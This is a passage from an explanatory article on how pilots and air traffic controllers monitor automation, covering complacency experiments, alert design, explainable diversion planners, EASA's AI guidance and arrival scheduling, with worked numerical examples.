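Mind-wandering can also help, since a mental break can improve vigilance afterwards. According to Mumaw and Billman, another study by Casner and Schooler found that pilots could suppress mind-wandering when they expected a short but important period of monitoring. This helps with a level-off the pilot knows is coming, but not with an unexpected mode change. Casner and Schooler suggested that cockpit design and procedures leave pilots with little to think about when all goes well. An earlier study by one of them found that even a brief conversation about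 the aircraft's position and where it was going could restore pilots' awareness.

### The complacency experiments

The vigilance decrement can occur when a person has nothing to do except watch. Complacency, by contrast, usually means checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 participants in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment.

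In this experiment, 24 adults used a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the right levels. Meanwhile, an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected most malfunctions. If it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half of the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, at 14 malfunctions caught per block for some and nine for the others. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. Everyone completed 12 blocks over four sessions, and the automation failed completely in the last two blocks.

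Participants whose automation varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer. The averages usually quoted are 82 percent and 33 percent. When the automation failed completely, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up. In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very well whether or not reliability was constant. The effect therefore seems to have required competition from other tasks.

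The experimenters may have contributed to the low detection rate by telling participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, but also to supervise the automation. Undetected malfunctions disappeared after ten seconds, so participants may never have learned how many they missed. Airline pilots also get little feedback about harmless mode changes they fail to notice. But cockpit equipment is far more reliable than the experiment's automation, which missed at least one malfunction in eight.

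### When missing a fault is reasonable

Someone who checks the gauges at sensible intervals will still miss some faults. In this experiment, a participant who looked every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the ten-second malfunctions, even if they noticed every malfunction that was under way when they looked. To catch 82 percent, they would have to look about every 12 seconds, which would take more time away from the other tasks. The detection rate alone doesn't show which schedule is better. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who objected that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

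A simple model shows what sensible checking might look like. Suppose that each check costs an amount c in attention, failures occur at an average rate f, and each second before someone notices a failure costs k. If the person checks every T seconds, a failure lasts T/2 seconds on average before detection. The total cost per second is

c/T + fkT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/fk). If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. If a late detection becomes 100 times more costly, the best interval becomes ten times shorter. It is therefore rational to check reliable equipment less often, as long as a missed failure is not too serious.

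The 1992 results do not fit this account neatly. Within the constant-reliability group, the automation missed seven malfunctions per block for some participants and two for others, yet the two subgroups did not differ significantly in detection. If people had adjusted their checking to the failure rate, those with the less reliable system should have checked more often. But each subgroup had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants may also not have known how often the automation failed.

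*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a similar simulation. Unlike the optimum in the simple model above, this one was the same at every level of reliability. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Whether people count as complacent therefore depends on which model of good monitoring is used to judge them.

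Later work also makes the effect of reliability less certain. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored three automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. They gave each display roughly equal attention, and reliability had little effect on how well they detected failures. They overlooked about 2.5 times as many misses (problems the automation failed to report) as false alarms. High workload made detection worse.

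The effect of workload agrees with the 1993 finding that competing tasks matter. But participants divided their attention equally, which suggests that they did not simply look less at the most reliable display. The experiment is not a direct replication, because it compared displays with different levels of reliability, while the 1993 experiments mainly compared constant with varying reliability. Varying reliability improved detection in the laboratory, but making cockpit equipment fail more often is not a sensible way to keep pilots alert.

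### Trust, reliance and complacency

Accident reports sometimes treat trust, reliance and complacency as the same thing. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the machine will do its job in uncertain conditions. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine do the job. A pilot who distrusts the autothrottle may still rely on it while dealing with an engine problem, and one who trusts it completely may still check it because the airline requires checks. Complacency is a judgement that someone is monitoring less than the situation warrants.

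Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. To measure reliance, they record how often people use the automation, accept its advice or leave it running after an error. Complacency is harder to measure because researchers need to know how often a person checked the automation and how often they should have. Parasuraman's group developed a questionnaire that uses people's attitudes to measure their potential for complacency, but the answers do not show whether someone failed to check the automation during a particular flight.

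Another method is to ask pilots how often they check. Hemant Bhana surveyed 276 pilots at one US airline (AeroSafety World, 2010). The table gives their answers to four of the questions.

| Check | Said they did it at least 86 percent of the time | Said they did it at most 15 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The mode, when starting a descent, levelling off or making a similar change | 76% | 0% |
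| The mode, after a runway change that required reprogramming | 54% | 6% |
| The mode, after an interruption such as a cabin problem | 20% | 13% |
| The map in plan view, to confirm the aircraft was heading to the right waypoint after a shortcut | 32% | 38% |

Bhana attributed the differences largely to the airline's manual. The manual had an instruction in bold type to be aware of the modes in every phase of flight, but little guidance about checking them after an interruption. Clear instructions may well improve monitoring. However, the survey, though anonymous, could show the same pattern if pilots tended to report whatever the manual required.

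The 747-400 pilots in the eye-tracking study often failed to verify their mode selections, which is a reason to doubt the high figures in the first row. They flew for different airlines and faced deliberately difficult events, so the comparison is only suggestive. The survey is probably less reliable as a measure of how often pilots check than as a guide to when they check less.

### A second pair of eyes

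An airliner has two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. Suppose each misses 35 percent of mode changes. If their misses are independent, about 12 percent of mode changes will be missed by both. If they always look at the same displays at the same time, that figure could be close to 35 percent.

Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the gaze of 17 Boeing 737 crews and found a worrying overlap in where the two pilots looked. With the autopilot engaged, the pilot flying looked less at the attitude display and more at the navigation display. The pilot monitoring made the same shift instead of covering the attitude display. When both pilots miss the same change, investigators may call it inadequate monitoring, although each may have been looking where pilots normally look.

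In a report summarised by Rosenkrans, a 737-700 captain described how turbulence from another aircraft apparently knocked the plane out of heading select mode while it was turning to an assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed the mode change or saw the plane pass the heading, and it was about 70 degrees off course when a controller intervened.

Even when one pilot notices a mode change, the other may not find out. The pilot who noticed may assume it was obvious, hesitate to correct a more senior colleague or become busy with a radio call. Many airlines therefore require pilots to announce mode changes aloud. This gives the other pilot a chance to disagree, but someone still has to notice the change first. An announcement made from habit is also little evidence that either pilot has thought about what the aircraft will do next.

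Researchers are trying to use gaze to detect problems while people work. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* describes a program that identified, with 97 percent accuracy, which member of a two-person crew was flying and which was monitoring. Future cockpits might use such data to detect when a pilot is overloaded and take over some tasks. But the program relied mainly on how often and how long each person looked at the tracking task. That is a natural clue to who is flying, but it is much harder to detect that a pilot has failed to understand a mode.

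A warning might be more useful if it were based on the time since either pilot last looked at an important display. Mumaw and Billman list this interval among the available measures and note that total looking time can hide long gaps. For example, a pilot who looks at the mode annunciation for 72 seconds in an hour has looked at it for 2 percent of the time, even if all 72 seconds fall in the first ten minutes. A system that tracked the interval could detect a neglected annunciation, but it would not have raised an alarm about the nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and left it engaged.

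## Displays, alerts and explanations that support monitoring

A display can help a pilot who lacks information more than one who misunderstands it. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro names inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the automation's state as the two main causes of surprise, and argues that no single remedy can deal with both. Training is the usual remedy for a faulty mental model, but designers can also reduce how much pilots need to know, for example by showing what the aircraft will do next as well as the name of the mode.

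### Showing what the aircraft will do

The simplest improvements make it harder to mistake one value for another. On the Airbus A320, for example, pilots enter vertical speed and flight path angle in the same window. According to Olson, the crew of an A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992 meant to enter an angle of about three degrees but commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with four digits, so the two values no longer look alike.

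Feary and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, tested a larger change in a NASA simulator. Their experimental mode annunciation described the aircraft's vertical behaviour instead of naming its control modes. One group of airline pilots flew with no special preparation, another had extra training in the vertical guidance logic, and a third had the same training plus the new display. The extra training improved performance, and the display improved it further. The experiment does not show whether the display would help pilots without the training.

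A vertical profile display shows the planned path from the side, with the aircraft's position on it. Without one, pilots have to work out the path from altitudes and distances on the FMS pages, where errors are easy to miss. Olson reports that in one simulator study, nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. On a profile display, the crew that levelled off at 29,000 feet with 31,000 still in the computer would have seen the planned cruise 2,000 feet above them. But the FMS draws the profile from its own data, so a wrong wind entry produces a wrong path that looks normal.

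Pilots also need to see how close the automation is to its limits. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine near San Francisco. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot used more and more control force to keep the wings level. The crew could have found signs of this on their displays, but nothing marked the autopilot's limit or drew attention to it. When they disconnected the autopilot, the force they needed surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

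A display of future behaviour could have helped the 747-400 pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and left it engaged. If it had shown the planned path continuing level past the top of descent, they would not have needed to remember what the mode does there. But predictions further ahead depend on more assumptions about the wind, the controller and the pilot's next action, so they are more likely to be wrong.

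Touch cues address a different failure, in which the pilot does not notice a mode change. Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good Vibrations*, used vibrations on the wrist to signal uncommanded mode changes. Pilots detected more of the changes, and detected them faster, than with the usual visual display, even while doing other visual tasks. But a vibration shows only that something has changed, so the pilot still has to read the new mode and understand it.

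Removing modes would reduce what pilots have to learn, but airlines disagree about which ones they can do without. Designers can also simplify the rules for changing between modes. In the flight path angle mode involved at Alice Springs, selecting a higher altitude cancelled a level-off that had already begun. Removing that exception would give pilots less to remember, but the aircraft might then level off at an altitude the pilot had just replaced.

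### Why most alerts can be false

An alert can reach a pilot who is not looking at the relevant display, but pilots will respond reliably only if alerts are correct often enough. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 10,000 checks, and a detector catches 99 percent of faults and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of fault-free checks. The table shows the expected results for a million checks.

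| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 1,000 | 1,099 |
| No alert | 1 | 998,900 | 998,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alerts are right, or about 9 percent. In general,

share of alerts that are right = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)a),

where p is the base rate (the share of checks in which a fault is present), d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. The result is low because healthy checks outnumber faulty ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces many alerts.

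Better detection would hardly increase the share of alerts that are correct, which would be 9.1 percent even if the detector caught every fault. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would raise the share to about 50 percent, but designers usually do this by requiring stronger evidence for an alert, which delays some alerts and causes the detector to miss more faults. The absence of an alert is very informative in this example, because a fault is present in only about one in a million checks that produce no alert.

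An alert that is right 9 percent of the time can still be worth obeying. If responding to a false alert always does the same amount of harm, and responding to a true one always prevents the same amount, then responding reduces harm on average when the harm prevented is more than about ten times the harm done. A terrain warning easily meets this test, since an unnecessary climb does little harm compared with a crash. An equally accurate alert for a minor fault would be a nuisance, and pilots who learned to ignore it would usually be right.

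A second detector can help if its errors are independent of the first detector's. If both have the accuracy given above and the alert sounds only when both detect a fault, about 99 percent of alerts will be right, but the pair will miss about 2 percent of faults. A second detector that uses the same faulty sensor as the first would not help, because both would make the same mistake.

Likelihood alarms show roughly how strong the evidence for a fault is, which a single alert does not. Suppose the detector shows red when the evidence is strong and amber when it is weak. Of the 99 detected faults, 80 produce red alerts and 19 produce amber, while 20 of the 1,000 false alarms are red and 980 are amber. Red alerts are then right 80 percent of the time, and amber ones about 2 percent. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, found that such alarms could help people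 divide their attention between a tracking task and a monitoring task without necessarily adding to the load. However, people may come to ignore the amber alerts, and in this example they would then miss 19 real faults.

In airliners, the colour of an alert normally indicates its priority rather than its probability. Red warnings and amber cautions both require immediate awareness, but a warning also requires an immediate response, while the response to a caution can come later. An advisory mainly requires awareness. A probable engine fire may therefore need a warning, while a certain failure of a spare pump may need only an advisory. Using the same colours to show likelihood would confuse the two. Designers also suppress less urgent alerts during take-off, when distracting the crew could do more harm than delaying the alert.

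Someone absorbed in another task may miss even an accurate, urgent alert. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe an experiment in which a conflict with the automation led operators to persist with what they were doing and narrow their attention. A louder alarm may not change an operator's mind about what the problem is.

### How a planner can explain itself

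An alert draws attention to a problem, but a pilot deciding whether to accept a diversion also needs the reasons for it. For example, if a planner recommends Airport A when Airport B is closer, the pilot needs to know why.

| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 110 nautical miles | 70 nautical miles |
| Runway length | 8,000 feet | 6,000 feet |
| Landing distance the aircraft needs | 6,100 feet | 6,300 feet |
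| Fuel on landing, above the required reserve | 400 kg | 650 kg |

One form of explanation shows the constraints and the margin the plan leaves on each. At Airport A, for example, the plan leaves 1,900 feet of spare runway but only 400 kilograms of spare fuel. An aircraft burning 40 kilograms a minute would use that fuel in ten minutes of waiting. A pilot who sees this margin knows to ask about delays at A before accepting the plan.

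Another kind of explanation answers the question "why A rather than B?" The planner tries to make a new plan that requires the flight to go to B, and reports what goes wrong. In this example, B's runway is 300 feet too short. If B were usable but less attractive, the planner could report the extra cost or risk instead. This explanation is more useful than a list of everything the planner considered, because the pilot already has an alternative in mind.

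The pilot may still object that B's runway is long enough. In model reconciliation, the planner compares its own model of the situation with a model of what the user believes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), by Chakraborti and colleagues, treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's model that make the planner's choice look best to the user too. The planner searches for the smallest such set. For example, if the pilot thinks B's runway is dry, the planner may only need to say that it is wet. It can leave out the distance and fuel, on which they agree.

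The planner has to guess what the pilot believes, which is difficult. The basic method also assumes that the planner's model is correct. If another crew has just told the pilot that B's runway is dry, the planner's data needs correcting, so a practical system should let pilots change the data and rerun the planner.

None of these explanations can reveal a factor that is missing from the planner's model. In Layton and colleagues' flight planning experiment, the computer could have accurately explained that its eastern route avoided all the forecast storms, which might have made a poor route more persuasive.

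### NASA's diversion recommender

NASA developed the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner to help people on the ground find landing sites for aircraft in trouble. It evaluates runways within 200 nautical miles, considering factors such as weather, runway length and terrain. It grew out of an emergency landing planner for the cockpit, which Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) had used in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*.

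In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground operators and divert aircraft under time pressure. Each pilot handled six scenarios with six aircraft each, for a total of 432 decisions. One version of the planner gave a recommendation with basic facts about the airport and approach. A second added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, such as 55 percent, and a third also gave the reasons for that estimate. Pilots could look up the underlying information in all three versions.

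The pilots trusted the planner most when it gave reasons and least when it gave only a recommendation. They also checked it more when it gave only a recommendation, consulting the weather broadcast or approach charts for 62 to 65 percent of the diversions, compared with 28 to 44 percent in the other versions. The next table shows how often they looked at alternatives to the recommended airport. The planner rated the best option as low-risk (at least an 80 percent chance of success) for half the aircraft and high-risk (a 40 to 65 percent chance) for the rest.

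| What the planner showed | Explored alternatives, low-risk aircraft | Explored alternatives, high-risk aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% |
| Recommendation and chance of success | 38% | 76% |
| Recommendation, chance of success and reasons | 37% | 78% |

Pilots seem to have used the probability to decide where to spend their time, which is a sensible way to manage six aircraft. They accepted the recommendation with less searching when the probability was high and kept looking for something better when it was low. The reasons had little effect beyond that of the probability, so the change in checking should not be attributed to a better understanding of the planner.

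The abstract reports that pilots agreed with the planner more often as it explained more, but the effect was not statistically significant. Agreement was already high, between 73 and 95 percent, and an experiment with 12 pilots could have missed a modest change.

A bigger limitation is that the planner never gave a bad recommendation by its own standards, since even for the high-risk aircraft its algorithm had found no better option. Less checking therefore did no harm in the experiment, and the results cannot show whether explanations help pilots reject a poor plan. If a low-risk recommendation depended on an error that pilots could find only by checking the weather broadcast or charts, pilots who checked as often as these did would catch at most about a third of such errors when they saw the probability, compared with almost two-thirds when they did not.

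Many of the pilots said they wanted the planner to bring up the relevant weather and charts automatically, because they had to search several menus to check a recommendation. This would make checking easier without trying to persuade them that the plan was right. One pilot suggested a decision method that was effectively the one the planner already used, so even the fullest explanation had not made the planner's logic clear to him.

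Sadler and colleagues cite studies in which more transparent automation increased trust and others in which it made no difference. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), participants classified reviews or answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Unlike the NASA pilots, these participants could not investigate a recommendation, but the result is a good reason to test explanations with wrong plans as well as right ones.

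### What consent catches, and what it costs

An explanation can influence a decision only if the person gets to decide, and pilots generally want to. *Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or were dealing with a less critical task. Of these pilots, 78.2 percent had been surprised by automation.

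In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether consent gives pilots the control they expect. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents and responded to clearances from air traffic control. Each descent included a conflict that should have led the pilot to reject or correct what the automation was about to do.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides such conflicts into two types. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is unsuitable or impossible, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is reasonable, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an unexpected way.

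Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst with implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected, as happens when a runway change deletes altitude restrictions.

Automatic loading of clearances sent by data link made pilots less aware of the aircraft's current state and less likely to notice that an instruction to descend would make the aircraft climb. When the climb began, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice inappropriate behaviour. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but did not yet have enough experience to make up for it.

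Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation did worse. The first result makes sense because a pilot who trusts the controller may not question a clearance. The second is a reason not to assume that distrust improves checking. But it is a correlation, and pilots who understood the automation poorly may have both distrusted it and missed more conflicts.

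These results show that management by consent can fail, but not that management by exception would catch more conflicts. Under management by exception, operators who object early may have too little evidence, but waiting may leave them little opportunity to recover.

Suppose, for illustration, that two of every 100 proposals are wrong, and that pilots catch half of these under management by consent but only a quarter under management by exception. Consent then prevents one more wrong action in every 200 proposals. If it requires an extra 20 seconds of the pilot's attention per proposal, preventing that action takes about 67 minutes. This would be worthwhile for diversions but not for cabin temperature. If time pressure reduces the share caught under consent to a quarter as well, the extra attention prevents no additional wrong actions.

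Waiting for human approval can also be dangerous. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 27 people flew simulated reconnaissance missions with different forms of automated assistance. One form, which steered around enemy threats without waiting for approval, reduced damage to the aircraft but made missions longer. When participants were busy, their awareness of the situation fell as the automated pilot became more complex. Acting without approval may be justified when a threat is close, but it can leave the person less prepared to take over.

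### What certification asks of designers

Two rules for large aeroplanes address these problems directly, and the US and European versions are similar. The first, 25.1302, covers equipment that the crew uses in flight. Applicants must show that trained pilots can safely perform all the tasks the equipment is intended for. Controls and information must be clear, accessible and suited to the urgency of the task. Any equipment behaviour that matters to the crew must be predictable and unambiguous, and must let them intervene appropriately. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help pilots manage errors that designers can reasonably expect.

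The other rule, 25.1329, covers autopilots, autothrottles and flight directors. It requires displays to show the current mode, armed modes and mode changes. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. The rule also requires protection against flying too fast or too slowly while the system is in use. The Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco was a type certified before this version of the rule.

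The autopilot must also avoid creating a hazard when a pilot pushes against it. Olson describes a 1994 accident in which this protection was missing. The copilot of an Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya accidentally engaged the go-around mode. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots tried to push it down, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

Manufacturers can demonstrate compliance through analysis, comparison with earlier designs, and trials with pilots. Trials can miss uncommon problems. If a mode change would confuse one pilot in 20, there is a 60 percent chance that it will confuse none of ten test pilots. The rules do not automatically apply to aircraft already in service, and new versions of old designs can sometimes follow older standards.

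### EASA's guidance on AI

The designers of a planner that uses machine learning may not be able to specify all its behaviour in advance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing additional guidance for such systems. Its paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) divides AI applications into four levels.

| EASA level | What the AI does | A comparable diversion aid |
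|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without directly interacting with the user or influencing a decision | Sorts weather data in the background |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Recommends an airport |
| 2 | Cooperates or collaborates with a person, and takes some decisions or actions under human oversight | Changes the route while the pilot supervises |
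| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Chooses an airport and flies there by itself |

(The examples in the last column are illustrative, not EASA's.) Human-AI teaming belongs to level 2, which EASA covered in the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024. Under the guidance, designers have to consider whether the supervisor's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, and provide suitable training, alerts and ways to override the system and recover.

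EASA also asks for explanations that suit the user and the situation. Engineers may need to know how a model produced an output, while a pilot may need only the two or three facts that could change the decision. Designers therefore have to choose how much detail to show, when to show it and for how long.

Much of this framework is still provisional. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes them as technology-independent requirements covering transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's list of recent documents, prepared for the September conference, does not include it.

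In June 2026 EASA also published a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds level 3 applications and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions. EASA already applies its first two concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for features that the ordinary rules do not adequately cover.

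EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. For AI tools that aviation organisations use, it suggests that formal qualification may be unnecessary if someone fully and independently verifies every output. Pilots in the NASA experiment left many recommendations unchecked, so an organisation should measure how much verification actually takes place.

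## Scheduling air and rail traffic

Several airliners can each have a good flight plan and still reach the same runway in the same minute. An arrival scheduler is a program that puts them in order and assigns each one a landing time. The controller who supervises it must judge a plan for the whole queue and depends on the crews to carry it out. Railway signallers supervise similar programs, which set the order of trains through junctions.

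### How an arrival scheduler works

In the 1980s, NASA and the FAA began developing the Center TRACON Automation System, or CTAS. In the United States, a center controls aircraft en route and a TRACON controls those near an airport. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes the three tools in CTAS. The first, the traffic management advisor, starts planning when an aircraft is about 200 miles, or 45 minutes, from its final approach.

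The advisor predicts when each aircraft could land if no other traffic were in the way. It then applies the spacing rules. Every aircraft leaves turbulent air behind it, and a light aircraft needs a longer gap behind a heavy one because the wake could roll the light one over. The advisor looks for an efficient order within these rules and assigns each aircraft a time at the runway or at a point before it. The delay is the assigned time minus the predicted time.

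The advisor sends that delay to controllers who can slow the aircraft while it is still far away. An aircraft that is 45 minutes out can arrive three minutes later by flying about 6 percent slower. An aircraft only ten minutes out would have to fly 23 percent slower, so the controller would probably send it on a longer path instead.

The second tool, the descent advisor, suggests a speed and a point to start descending so that the aircraft meets its assigned time. If these cannot absorb the delay, it suggests a detour. The third tool helps controllers near the airport with the landing order and choice of runway, and a more active version also suggests speeds and headings. It can quickly reschedule the queue when an aircraft abandons its approach or a runway closes.

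Schedulers differ in how detailed their advice to the controller is. COMPAS, a German system in use at Frankfurt since 1991, displayed a single letter beside each aircraft. X meant to speed it up by as much as two minutes, O to do nothing, R to delay it by up to four minutes, and H to hold it for longer. The controller still had to work out how to carry out the advice. CTAS might recommend a particular speed or altitude, which saves work but gives the controller less reason to think about alternatives.

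When controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth used the third tool with live traffic, traffic flow improved by 13 percent and they gained confidence in its advice. Field tests showed no increase in workload. However, developers had spent years adapting CTAS to local practice and had let controllers compare its advice with their own decisions before relying on it. A scheduler installed with less preparation might not do as well. The FAA later deployed the traffic management advisor nationwide and developed it into Time-Based Flow Management.

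The National Research Council thought complacency unlikely at first because controllers still had to speak each instruction to the pilot. But it noted that a successful scheduler fills the gaps between aircraft, which leaves controllers less room to recover if the advice fails.

### The order with the least delay

Suppose that heavy aircraft A, light aircraft B and heavy aircraft C could land at 0, 60 and 90 seconds. A light aircraft must stay 150 seconds behind a heavy one. A heavy aircraft must stay 90 seconds behind another heavy one and 70 seconds behind a light one. These numbers are illustrative. The table compares two possible landing orders.

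| Order | A lands (delay) | B lands (delay) | C lands (delay) | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 s (0 s) | 150 s (90 s) | 220 s (130 s) | 220 s |
| A, C, B | 0 s (0 s) | 240 s (180 s) | 90 s (0 s) | 180 s |

The order A, C, B has the lowest total delay of the six possible orders, but it doubles B's delay. Each second of delay counts equally in the total, whichever aircraft it affects, but a controller may know that B is short of fuel or has a sick passenger on board, or that C has plenty of time.

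The controller also has to consider how C would get ahead of B. They are only 30 seconds apart, so C may have to overtake B, which means extra instructions and closer monitoring. If the controller is already busy, saving 40 seconds may not be worth it.

A scheduler that minimises total delay can also push the same aircraft back repeatedly. Suppose another heavy aircraft, D, could land at 180 seconds. The order with the least total delay is now A, C, D, B, which delays B by 270 seconds and the others not at all. Designers can limit how many places an aircraft may lose, but this increases the total delay.

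Even a fair order can be hard to change once many people have planned around it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2011), from a European air traffic research programme, warned that more precise planning can make it harder for pilots and controllers to deal with disruptions. After workshops with both groups, the project advised developers to consider informal arrangements as well as official procedures, and to leave room for last-minute changes. The project did not measure how much flexibility any particular scheduler removed.

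### When crews fly the same schedule differently

The accuracy of a scheduler's landing times depends on how well it predicts the way crews will fly. Kaneshige, Sharma and colleagues (*Flight-Deck Strategies and Outcomes When Flying Schedule-Matching Descents*) tested this at NASA with ten airline crews in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Each crew flew eight descents into Los Angeles with scripted speed instructions. Crews flying identical scenarios took markedly different times to complete the approach.

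Some of the variation came from a new kind of instruction that NASA had developed for its scheduling tools. In one scenario, a controller told crews to fly at 340 knots until a waypoint called GRAMM and then resume the published speeds. The published speed at GRAMM was 280 knots, so the scheduler predicted that crews would slow down before they got there. One crew did, five started to slow down at the waypoint, and two started several miles later. The other two kept their speed until the controller gave them a new one.

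If these were ground speeds, an aircraft that flew 20 nautical miles at 340 knots instead of 280 would arrive 45 seconds early. In the example with three aircraft, B and C were only 30 seconds apart, so an error of that size could make the chosen order a poor one.

The automation caused some of the problems. After an aircraft passed a waypoint, the FMS removed it and its speed from the page, and some crews then resumed the speed for the next waypoint by mistake. One crew entered a temporary speed of 220 knots and expected the computer to accelerate the aircraft to 280 knots afterwards, but it didn't because it treated the published speed as a maximum. Crews also responded differently to ordinary instructions, especially while slowing down, because they used different modes and extended the speedbrakes at different times. On seven occasions, an aircraft crossed a waypoint at least 1,000 feet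 too high.

The researchers asked for speed changes about twice as large as they expected the scheduler to need, and gave the crews no training, so the experiment probably exaggerates the variation in normal use. But it does show that a scheduler cannot assume crews will interpret an unfamiliar instruction in the same way.

Variation in landing times reduces the number of aircraft a runway can handle. If landing times vary around the schedule with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, and the errors of successive aircraft are independent, the gap between two aircraft has a standard deviation of about 21 seconds. To keep that gap long enough 95 percent of the time, the scheduler has to add about 35 seconds to the required minimum. For heavy aircraft that need 90 seconds between landings, this cuts capacity from 40 landings an hour to about 29. Controllers can correct the spacing along the way,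 so the real loss would be smaller. A flight management system that can aim for a required time of arrival could also reduce it.

### Advice on resolving conflicts

Controllers also have to keep aircraft apart before they join the queue. A conflict probe projects each aircraft's path forward to find pairs that will come too close. The probe in CTAS's descent advisor projected paths up to 20 minutes ahead. If it found a conflict, it suggested changing speed or altitude, and suggested a turn only if neither would work.

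Suppose two aircraft are flying at 480 knots at the same altitude, on tracks that cross at right angles. One is 80 nautical miles from the crossing point and the other is 84. They will pass about 2.8 nautical miles apart, but the controller must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart. Slowing the second aircraft by 18 knots would be just enough to achieve this. The controller could also move one aircraft up or down by 1,000 feet, or turn the second so that it passes farther behind the first. All three options are safe, so the choice depends on the surrounding traffic, fuel use and the controller's habits.

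People are bad at projecting several changing flight paths at once, which is a good reason to give the task to a computer. The National Research Council argued, however, that the computer should have less authority when an action's result is uncertain. For example, it can safely transfer an aircraft from one controller to another by itself, but a pilot may misunderstand its instructions or be unable to comply with them.

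Automated advice can make a controller's decisions better or worse. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* describes an experiment in which 24 participants each made 2,400 judgements about whether two aircraft would come too close, with or without an automated aid that was right 90 percent of the time. *Modelling Human Use of Automated Advice* reports that correct advice made people more accurate, while incorrect advice made them slower and less accurate. Its model suggests that advice made people less ready to give the opposite answer, but that they still judged the aircraft themselves. This would explain why people can still reject wrong advice but take longer to do so.

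### The dilemma of when to step in

Predictions also get less reliable further into the future. A 10-knot error in the computer's estimate of an aircraft's speed will put its predicted position off by about 3.3 nautical miles after 20 minutes, but by only half a nautical mile after three. A controller who acts at the first warning may therefore disturb traffic unnecessarily, but waiting may leave few options.

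In the 1990s, proposals known as "free flight" would have made deciding whether to intervene central to the controller's job. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would manage by exception, stepping in only when something went wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) studied how this might work. They gave four experienced controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot a set of future rules and an incident to resolve together.

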